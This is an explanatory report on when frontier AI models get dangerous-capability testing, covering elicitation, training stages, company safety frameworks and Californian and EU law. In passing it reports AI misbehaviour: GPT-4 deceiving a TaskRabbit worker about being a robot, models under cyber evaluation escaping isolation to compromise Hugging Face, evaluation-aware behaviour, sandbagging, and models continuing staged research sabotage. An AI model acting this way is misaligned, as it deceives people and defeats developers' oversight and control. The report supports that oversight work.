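# When to test frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities: once before release, or repeatedly during development

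## What is tested, and the points in a model's life at which it can be tested

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone build a biological weapon. The companies that train the most advanced ("frontier") models run these evaluations, as do government institutes and non-profit groups. Most of this testing happens shortly before a company releases a model to customers or the public, though the model exists well before then. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and released it the following March. During such a gap, the developer keeps changing the model, and its staff may already be using it. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much testing should happen during this period.

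### Ability and tendency

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which had contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several research institutes. In the paper, "extreme" means harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It lists nine abilities that could contribute to such harm, including deception, political strategy and long-horizon planning. Company policies have since concentrated on a shorter list. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, names biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping the copies running) and automated AI research.

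To test cyber capabilities, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model attacks without human help. The hardest of them, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off and no defenders watching the network, so the result is good evidence of the models' capabilities but weak evidence of what a customer could do with the public version.

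In biology, nobody can safely test the outcome itself, so evaluators often measure "uplift", which is how much better people do at parts of the task with a model than without one. OpenAI measured GPT-4's uplift on tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. According to daily.dev's summary of the study, participants with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate and complete answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI also had no settled threshold for how much uplift should count as dangerous. Evaluators still use this study design, although GPT-4 is long obsolete.

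For autonomous AI research, evaluators give a model the kind of work that people at an AI company do. Results can differ so much between tests that one benchmark is not enough to measure "research ability". OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 95% of the company's coding-interview problems for researchers when it had 100 attempts at each, but failed all ten trials of METR's machine-learning engineering tasks. Models have since improved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found a better way to train a small language model on a public benchmark, and that outside competitors adopted the method.

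Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do, while alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do. For example, a capability test might check whether a coding assistant can plant a subtle security flaw in software, and an alignment evaluation might check whether it does so unasked. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluators to look for models that pursue long-term goals nobody gave them, resist shutdown or collude with other AI systems.

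In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview about the team that tested that model, Barnes noted that a model may fail a task because it refuses or because it lacks the skill. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret, since a model that recognises it is being tested (researchers call this evaluation awareness) may behave well for that reason. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) discusses "honeypots", staged situations in which a model could misbehave and apparently get away with it. Honeypots can expose a bad tendency, but good behaviour in them does not establish that the model's tendencies are good.

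Assessing the risk of loss of control requires evidence about both a model's capabilities and its tendencies. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot readily stop or correct them. METR began by measuring what agents can do on a computer, and more recently has studied whether they might take actions no human intended and whether people could detect and contain those actions. If a model plainly lacks the skill to escape its operators' control, its tendencies matter less in this assessment. Once it has that skill, the case for its safety depends on its tendencies and the controls around it.

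### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A model rarely performs at its best on the first attempt. Elicitation means drawing out that best performance through prompting, tools or further training, and according to Barnes it takes up most of an evaluator's effort. The team would give GPT-4 a task, such as using a credit card to set up a server running a copy of itself, and watch where it failed. If slightly different tools might have got it past that point, they supplied them and tried again. GPT-4 had no good way to browse the web, so a person acted as the browser and followed its commands. Sometimes a person chose the most promising of several next steps the model proposed, or corrected facts it had made up to see whether there was a deeper problem behind the errors. Much of this was a substitute for fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour), which the team could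 not do at the time.

However hard evaluators work, a failure is weaker evidence about a model's ability than a success. Breaking into a test network shows that a model can break into that network, but a failure may be due to inability, a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or too few attempts. The test therefore gives a lower bound on the model's ability but no upper bound.

Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With better tools from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. The original testers could have found more of this ability by trying harder, but more effort only raises the minimum a model is known to be capable of, without establishing the maximum.

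How much this matters depends on the danger. For misuse, evaluators need to be better than likely attackers at eliciting a model's abilities, and they can have advantages such as access to a version without safety training. Theft would remove much of that advantage, because a thief with the weights (the numbers that make up the model) can fine-tune the model too. It is harder to put an upper limit on what a misaligned model can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that such a model might use abilities that no evaluator managed to elicit, or deliberately underperform on the test. Fine-tuning may reveal a hidden ability when people can supply examples of success, but they can't do that for an attack that humans have not yet discovered.

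Developers use capability thresholds to turn test results into decisions. A threshold is a level of ability at which a policy or law calls for stronger safeguards. In 2023 Barnes's team asked whether a model could plausibly replicate itself if no human resisted. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI designated Critical for cyber. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model at that level during development, regardless of release plans.

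A test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, so the model may already be past the threshold when its score reaches it. The usual remedy is to add a margin. METR (2024) suggested one that allows for later enhancements, whether the developer makes them before the next round of tests or someone else makes them to a stolen copy. A safety buffer applies the same idea to safeguards, making them stronger than present models need so that they also cover the models expected before the next check.

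Buffers depend on early warning, usually from a weaker "precursor" ability that appears before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart see two ways this can fail. The dangerous ability may follow its precursor so quickly that it appears between two scheduled tests, in which case testing more often would help. Or the two may appear at the same time, so that no testing schedule would give warning.

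### From pretraining to later upgrades

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Before the run starts, evaluators can test only weaker models, either earlier ones or small experimental ones, and try to forecast the new model's capabilities from the results. Once the run is under way, they can test the model itself, although a raw pretrained model follows instructions poorly and usually needs some extra training before a test of its skill as an agent is informative. Few people outside the training team have access at this stage. The main harm already possible is theft, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that stopping the run does not remove this risk, because the weights still exist.

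In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. For GPT-4, the scores reflected which answers human raters preferred. Current training also includes long tasks with computer tools, so a model may be acting on real machines, inside isolated "sandboxes", before any employee has used it for work. At this stage, evaluators can run full agent tests and look for unwanted behaviour in the training tasks themselves. From this stage on, the model's own actions can also cause harm, including during testing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident in which models under internal cyber evaluation escaped their isolation and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's September 2026 paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes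 written safety documentation before any frontier run of this kind continues.

Throughout both phases, engineers save checkpoints, which are versions of the model from particular points in training. Each is a complete model that someone could test, use or steal. The developer holds them all and can give outsiders access to some. Testing a series of checkpoints can show when an ability appeared. This is one use of training-run assessments, which examine the training run as well as the model it produces. A single early checkpoint is limited as evidence about the released model, which may be more capable.

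Once a company starts using a model internally, its employees and automated systems can run the model, often with access to internal code and computing power. METR warned in a 2025 essay that an insider could secretly misuse the model, and that a misaligned agent could sabotage research or copy its weights out of the company. METR therefore wanted developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. Internal use also lets evaluators watch the model do real work. When OpenAI gave some staff a long-running model in 2026, they encountered failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on those failures, and then restored limited use.

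In a limited release, the developer gives selected outsiders access to the model. Shevlane and colleagues favoured widening access gradually as evidence of safety accumulates, and early customers supply some of that evidence by finding uses nobody had planned for. Barnes warned that use by a developer's own staff, or by a few early customers, could carry nearly as much risk as a full public release. That seems too strong for misuse, because a developer can choose its first customers. It is more accurate for a model that might act on goals of its own, because one poorly supervised user would be enough for such a model to cause harm.

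By public release, the developer has a final checkpoint and safeguards around it, and evaluators can test the combination that people will use. US AISI (2024), the American government's counterpart to the British institute, did this with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, testing its cyber skills, its ability at software and AI development, and how well its safeguards held. Once the model is released, anyone can try to misuse it, at scale, and if the developer publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw them. METR criticises release-centred testing but accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms from misuse.

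A model's abilities can change after release. The Sonnet that US AISI tested was an upgrade under an existing name. Developers add training and tools, and users devise better prompts. Barnes observed that, as a result, capabilities might be very different a year later even if the company does nothing. Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing any update before launch if it could increase risk, and repeating the whole process for large changes. They suggested judging the size of a change by the amount of extra training relative to the original, or by the gain on important benchmarks.

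### How testing became tied to release

The practice took shape in early 2023, when a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, got early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team, which later became METR, tested whether the models could gain resources and evade human oversight. In the March 2023 public statement, Barnes wrote that the models could not carry out the dangerous activities but succeeded at several of the components. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, an online test meant to keep out bots, and claimed to have a vision impairment when the worker asked whether it was a robot. The evidence was seriously limited because ARC had tested an early version without fine-tuning, and OpenAI released a more capable one.

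The arrangement did not become routine immediately. The blog AI Lab Watch found that the team tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but had apparently received no special access since.

Early proposals called for testing during development as well as before release. ARC's statement called for evaluation before developers deploy models or scale them up. Three months later, Barnes wanted a lab to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, with checks after each modest increase in scale. Shevlane and colleagues had by then sketched a full timetable. Developers would study weaker models before a large training run, test at regular intervals during it, and pause if the results were sufficiently worrying. They would test again before release, possibly for a legally required minimum period, and keep reviewing the model afterwards. Shevlane and colleagues were more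 tentative about use by a developer's own staff, writing only that internal deployment of highly capable models "could require" prior evaluation. In October 2023 the UK government also recommended tests at several points during and after training.

Even so, testing in practice narrowed to the period just before release. METR's 2025 essay partly explains this by analogy with ordinary products. Carmakers crash-test cars and drug companies run clinical trials before sale, which makes sense when the customer bears most of the risk. Convenience probably mattered too. Just before release, the model has mostly stopped changing, the company must decide whether to release it, and outside evaluators know which version to ask for.

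There are now four main answers to the question of when to test:

- Test once, before release, and put the effort into a thorough assessment of the finished model with its safeguards in place.
- Test the strongest internal models on a fixed schedule, whether or not the company plans to release them.
- Require a check before each new stage of a model's life, starting before staff use, along the lines of the division between research, internal deployment and external deployment in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.
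- Assess continuously, with outside evaluators working inside the company, an arrangement that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 with METR and three other organisations.

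## When company policies and laws require testing

Companies wrote the first rules on when to test their models. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to do the same, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve published policies. Nine of them included commitments on when or how often to run evaluations. California and the European Union now also impose legal duties, but both let developers set much of the timetable.

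A deadline for testing is different from a deadline for publishing results or adding safeguards, and many current rules concern only publication. A company that publishes a risk report every six months may test its models every week. It may also start using a new model the day after a report is published and not tell the public about it for months.

### Company rules in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it complies with Californian and EU law. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced its earlier Frontier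 AI Framework. METR's comparison from December 2025 also covers Microsoft and xAI.

| Company | What sets off an evaluation or report | Models covered | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months since the last Risk Report; public release of a significantly more capable model; a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | All public models and some internal ones | Yes, if they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models already analysed |
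| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A planned release; a large advance in agents; a significant change in how people can use a model; an unexpected jump in an updated model | New or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold not yet addressed by safeguards | Yes, for significant agents that substantially advance the frontier; a development checkpoint if forecasts justify it |
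| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Release; an updated model; a suspected change in risk; a decision every six months on whether to update the report | Models within the scope of Californian and EU law | "In some cases", for the risk that a model evades oversight |
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning evaluations during the model's lifecycle | Frontier models | Large-scale internal use, for advanced AI-research capabilities |
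| Meta | Warning scores during development; release; trials on a share of users; a major incident | Frontier models and significant updates to them | Yes, "regularly", with no fixed interval |
| Microsoft | Screening during pretraining, after it and before deployment, with a deeper assessment where needed | Frontier models | Screening begins before any release |
| xAI | No commitment on frequency in METR's comparison | xAI's models, for malicious use and loss of control | — |

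Release is still the main trigger for testing at OpenAI. Under the Preparedness Framework, every frontier model that the company plans to release goes through automated tests with preset warning scores. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the results and can ask for "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. OpenAI tests again when there is a new model or a new way of using an old one, such as letting customers fine-tune it, rather than on a fixed schedule.

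OpenAI's framework can apply to models that stay inside the company in two ways. It covers an agent that represents a substantial increase in the capability frontier. OpenAI will also select a checkpoint to test if its forecasts suggest that a model could cause severe harm before release. In both cases, someone must already suspect that a model is a large advance, or dangerous, before the framework requires the tests that would check this.

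OpenAI's rules on safeguards are firmer. A model at the framework's High level for cyber needs protections against misalignment before large-scale internal use. In April 2025, OpenAI committed that if a model reached the Critical level, it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It had no such model at the time and expected to revise the framework before it had one. On 18 August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, after Astra had come close to the Critical level for cyber. Two weeks later OpenAI placed Astra at that level, and in November it described separate protections for research, internal use and release.

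Meta makes more use of warning scores. For each frontier model, it picks a "reference class" of comparable models and predicts what the new one will be able to do. During development, staff compare the model's performance with those predictions and watch for the skills that a dangerous use would require. A high enough score leads to further tests; for example, once a model codes to a certain standard, Meta would typically evaluate its cyber risk. This can focus testing on the right danger long before release, but it fails if the dangerous ability develops without the expected warning.

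Meta publishes "preparedness reports" with its releases. It also promises a preliminary assessment before it tries a more capable model on a small share of users, as in an A/B test. Meta must update the report after a major incident or for a wider form of release, such as publishing the weights of a model previously available only through its products.

Meta is much less specific about internal use. It commits to assessing the risk of catastrophe "regularly" and giving the authorities a summary "as appropriate", with faster updates if capabilities rise at an unprecedented rate. This vagueness is hard to reconcile with Meta's own analysis of loss of control, in which it treats that risk as about equally likely in internal and public use. In one scenario in that analysis, AI development speeds up until new capabilities emerge faster than the company can evaluate them. If Meta takes this scenario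 seriously, it has good reason to set a maximum interval between assessments.

Google DeepMind bases its framework on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. On its *Frontier Safety* page, the company promises protocols to detect these levels "throughout the model lifecycle". In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its approach to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced machine-learning research abilities, because these deployments can also pose risks. Version 3.1 of the framework added "tracked capability levels" in some domains to help the company spot and evaluate potential dangers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the new levels an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little accountability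 to outsiders.

In its deeper assessment, Microsoft grades a model's dangerous capabilities from low to critical and uses the grade to help decide on safeguards and deployment. xAI's policy heavily emphasizes numerical benchmarks, according to METR. A numerical limit is easier to check than a verbal one, but it has no effect until someone runs the benchmark.

### From compute intervals to Risk Reports

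Early policies set more definite testing schedules, based partly on growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. For example, doubling the computing power and getting twice as much out of each operation raises effective compute fourfold. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a comprehensive assessment at every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements made after training, such as better tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set the threshold at a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

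Anthropic paired its testing interval with a safety buffer, under which a model that passed its tests was supposed to need at least six times more effective compute to reach the dangerous level. The next test was due after a fourfold increase, which left a margin of a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). In principle, no model could reach the dangerous level unnoticed between tests.

The calculation works only if evaluators can tell how much more compute a model would need to become dangerous, and Anthropic found that it could not do this reliably. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it had relied instead on past observations and rough predictions. Anthropic thought the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It then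 replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results.

The same revision lengthened the three-month interval between evaluations to six months and kept the fourfold compute trigger. Anthropic had finished its latest round of evaluations three days late, and used the delay to improve elicitation. Even so, some tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic concluded that the three-month cycle made its teams prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough testing and better methods.

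This account deserves some scepticism because the company was explaining why it relaxed a rule it had just broken. But the gaps it admitted are real weaknesses that make a model look less capable than it is. The episode is good evidence that one company struggled to test thoroughly every three months in 2024. It is weaker evidence of what a company could manage now, with more automated tests and more capable models to help run them.

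Anthropic also stopped naming its tests in advance. From October 2024, it had to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the capability thresholds, using the best evidence available at the time. It dropped a rule that evaluators use 1% of compute on elicitation and instead required them to match the effort expected of potential attackers. These changes suit a field in which the best tests soon go out of date. They also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the company has kept its commitments, because a fixed date or percentage is easier to verify than a judgment about evidence or effort.

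OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no compute interval between tests. OpenAI observed that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which let the company release better models more often. It therefore wanted automated evaluations that could keep up, with periodic deeper studies to confirm that they still worked. The same advances make training compute a less reliable guide to when a model needs testing again. Effective compute should in principle account for better methods, but someone has to estimate the adjustment, and a sudden improvement is difficult to estimate before the model has been tested.

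Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also replaced the old evaluation cycle with Risk Reports. Each report assesses the risks of Anthropic's models together, describes the safeguards, and explains why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

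Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of its release schedule. Each report describes the situation as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It covers all public models, but covers internal models only if Anthropic has determined that they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. Internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research are included automatically.

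Between reports, a separate analysis is required when Anthropic publicly releases a significantly more capable model, or when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of the kinds just described. In the second case, Anthropic has 30 days from the determination to publish. For example, if staff start using a model on 1 March and the company makes this determination on 20 March, the analysis is due by 19 April. If it had made the determination on 1 March, the deadline would have been 31 March. Taking longer to decide therefore delays publication, and staff can use the model in the meantime.

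Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally, a process covered in its *Risk Report* (2026), but the 30-day rule allows the company to use a model before publication. The next Risk Report must discuss whether any such decision still appears reasonable. The rule for internal models also leaves out chemical and biological weapons. A model that raised only that danger could require a special analysis on public release, but not while it remained inside the company, despite the risk of theft.

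The switch from compute-based to calendar-based testing matters most if progress speeds up. When effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a fourfold increase takes ln 4 ÷ ln *g* years. Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with a ninefold yearly increase that becomes 81-fold. At the ninefold rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so a six-monthly check comes before it. At the 81-fold rate, a fourfold increase takes less than four months, and effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, more than the sixfold buffer Anthropic once wanted.

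A compute trigger would bring the next check forward automatically. Under the current policy, an earlier check depends on the company choosing the shorter end of its three-to-six-month range or recognising that a particular model needs an extra analysis. But a Risk Report covers things that a compute trigger can't, such as how well the monitoring of internal models works and whether safeguards have changed since the last report.

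GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gave the rewrite a mixed assessment in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It welcomes the gain in transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose about itself. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it will not follow. It also worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

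Outside review could partly offset the reliance on self-reporting. Anthropic requires it when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and has significant redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review of all or part of any report, though that review may be private. Reviewers receive the text after the chief executive has approved it and within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board's own, but on this timetable the findings can influence the next decision more easily than the one under review.

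### Californian and European law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. OpenAI describes these risks as ones that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Act does not prescribe how often a developer must run evaluations, but it makes the developer's published commitments legally binding. A company that promises to test every six months must therefore do so, while one that promises to test "as appropriate" is obliged to do very little.

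It therefore matters which document a company designates as its framework under the Act. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* and, when announcing it, said the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and deals with differing legal requirements in separate documents. The policy's promise of a Risk Report every three to six months is probably not enforceable under the Act unless one of those documents repeats it.

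SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. "Deploy" here means making the model available to a third party, so use by the developer's own staff does not trigger this requirement. But the framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

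Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule if they inform the office. The office therefore regularly receives information about models that nobody outside the company may have seen. But developers only have to summarise the assessments they have done, and the Act does not state how many they must do in each period or how thorough those must be.

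The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more explicit about testing during development. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's lifecycle, with a full assessment before they place the model on the EU market. They also agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose. The Code's examples include time elapsed, training compute, stages of development and changes in who has access. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

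Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send the AI Office a report on each model. They update it if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, which could happen after a serious incident or more training after release. For their most capable models on the market, they must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. OpenAI has written these exceptions into its own framework. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is coming within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

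The Code leaves companies considerable discretion over when to test, as OpenAI's wording shows. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations at appropriate trigger points, such as the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. Neither example is tied to a stage of training or an amount of compute. OpenAI adds that its risk assessment "may take place" throughout the lifecycle, including during development. Such language would make it difficult for a regulator to show that a company had missed a check.

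Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. Its requirements take effect in January 2027, and developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois' SB 315 provides for an annual audit, which can establish whether a developer followed its procedures but is too infrequent to check each new model. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, also limited to procedure.

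### Internal models and changing systems

Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how regulation applies to AI systems that companies use internally, and identified two gaps relevant to when models should be tested. The scope of the rules is unclear, and the rules apply fixed criteria to systems that keep changing.

A model that a company uses for its own research for four months and never releases shows the problem of scope most clearly. In California, the developer would have to cover catastrophic risk from this use in its framework and in its summaries to the state, but it would not have to publish a transparency report. In the EU, the main duties apply to models placed on the market. If the company never sells the model or builds it into a product, it can argue that those duties do not apply, even if it is the company's most capable model.

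OpenAI applies its *Frontier Governance Framework* to internal models only "in some cases", which it does not specify, and only for the risk that the models circumvent oversight. A safety framework hosted by METR (2025) is broader. It covers the risks of models that a company develops, makes available on the market or uses, so it applies to internal use whether or not that use counts as deployment.

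Static criteria for testing are a problem because better tools or wider access can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights. Several policies require a new assessment after a significant change but let the developer decide what counts as significant. Under Meta's framework, a model with "non-material" changes to its training or tools keeps the original model's risk rating. If a model is below OpenAI's High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for fine-tuned versions of it, unless the company has reason to believe that capabilities have risen significantly.

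Many small changes can add up to a large one without any of them requiring a test. Meta partly deals with this by comparing the computing resources used for an update with the total used for the last version that had a published report, so that successive rounds of training count together. Improvements in tools are harder to add up. Anthropic's older rule handled them more simply by requiring a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements, however small.

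A model can also pass the highest threshold in a developer's policy. Under the EU Code, as quoted by METR, a developer's risk tiers must include at least one that the model has not reached. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for cyber, and the highest is defined much like the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. Since OpenAI has placed Astra at the Critical level, the model appears to have reached the top tier, and OpenAI would need to add a fourth to satisfy the Code. Until a developer adds a higher tier, its evaluations can confirm that a model has passed the last threshold but can't warn that it is approaching another.

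Delaney and colleagues (2026) address the differences between jurisdictions with a common standard for reporting on internal use. Regulators could use the shared format to compare companies' accounts of their unreleased models, which is difficult while each developer chooses its own scope, terms and schedule.

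## The case for one thorough assessment before release

Companies that do most of their testing just before release also run some checks earlier, and hardly anyone objects to that. The strongest version of this view is that companies can run cheap automated tests throughout development, but should put most of their effort into testing the finished model shortly before release, when they can use expert attacks, human studies and long elicitation work.

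The fullest account of this practice is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it describes three common methods:

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer already considers safe enough, mostly using automated benchmarks.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique in biology.
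- A threat simulation acts out much of an attack from start to finish, for instance in an uplift study with novices.

Anthropic decided which biological safeguards to use for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the two models differed only modestly in biology. They also shared several weaknesses that had led Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic therefore released Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards it already used for similar models.

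### Release multiplies the possible misusers

Before release, only a developer's staff and a few invited outsiders can use a model. Afterwards millions of people can, and a few of them will want to do serious harm. The Forum suggests estimating this risk from the number of potential attackers, how likely they are to try and how likely they are to succeed. A simple version of that estimate is:

expected extra attacks = *N* × *p* × *s*

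The expected number of extra successful attacks is the number of people with access, multiplied by the share who would attempt an attack and by how much the model raises an attempt's chance of success. Suppose one person in a million would attempt an attack, and the model raises the chance of success by one percentage point. With 5,000 employees, the expected number of extra successful attacks is 0.00005. With 100 million users, it is 1. The inputs are invented, but with these group sizes, release raises the risk 20,000-fold whatever the other two values are, as long as they are the same for employees and users.

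This is a good argument for testing before release, and the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026 makes it more pressing. It applies best to what the Frontier Model Forum calls low-resource actors, who can't steal a model or build their own. The Forum thinks developers can assess this kind of misuse close to release. It makes exceptions for models that might act on their own or deceive their evaluators, and for abilities that a sophisticated thief could exploit. In those cases the number of users hardly matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, goes further. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, quotes him as saying that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

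### Testing the product people will use

The risk from a released model depends on its safeguards as well as its abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5, released to the public, has safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A capability test of the underlying model would give the same result for both, even though Anthropic warned that Fable 5 could cause serious damage without its safeguards. Evaluators need to test a version with the safeguards to find out how well they work.

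Release tests can also determine how strict the safeguards should be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the two had the strongest cyber abilities of any model the company had released. Anthropic therefore chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, knowing that its classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) would block some harmless work.

Even at this stage, some tests cover only part of the product. For the jailbreak evaluations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI attacked the model without the classifiers that protect the public version. Some automated attackers adapted to the model's answers, and OpenAI counted a series of attempts as a failure by the model if any one of them got harmful help. These results are useful for comparing models, but they probably understate how hard it is to misuse the public version.

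Evidence also suggests that developers can't safely assume a new model will behave like the last one. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 alongside two older models. None of the four began sabotaging research unprompted. When given a task in which sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did.

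All four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked, so a low rate is only weak reassurance. The scenarios also concern research inside an AI company, and a test just before public release may come too late for that use.

### A decision that outsiders can see

Outsiders rarely know when a company saves a checkpoint or gives its staff a new model. They do know when it releases one, and the company usually publishes a report at the same time, so customers, journalists and officials can ask about the test results. METR published its summaries for Mythos 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 on the days Anthropic launched those models.

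Release is also a natural point at which to stop. The Forum recommends giving a named decision-maker, separate from the team running the tests, the authority to refuse deployment. Companies do sometimes hold models back. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. But a company's own staff may still be able to use the models during a pause, so it does more to prevent public misuse than to prevent harm inside the company.

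Visibility is less useful if the developer chooses who has access. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, evaluators "have to stay on their good side". METR's agreement for testing GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR (2026) did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

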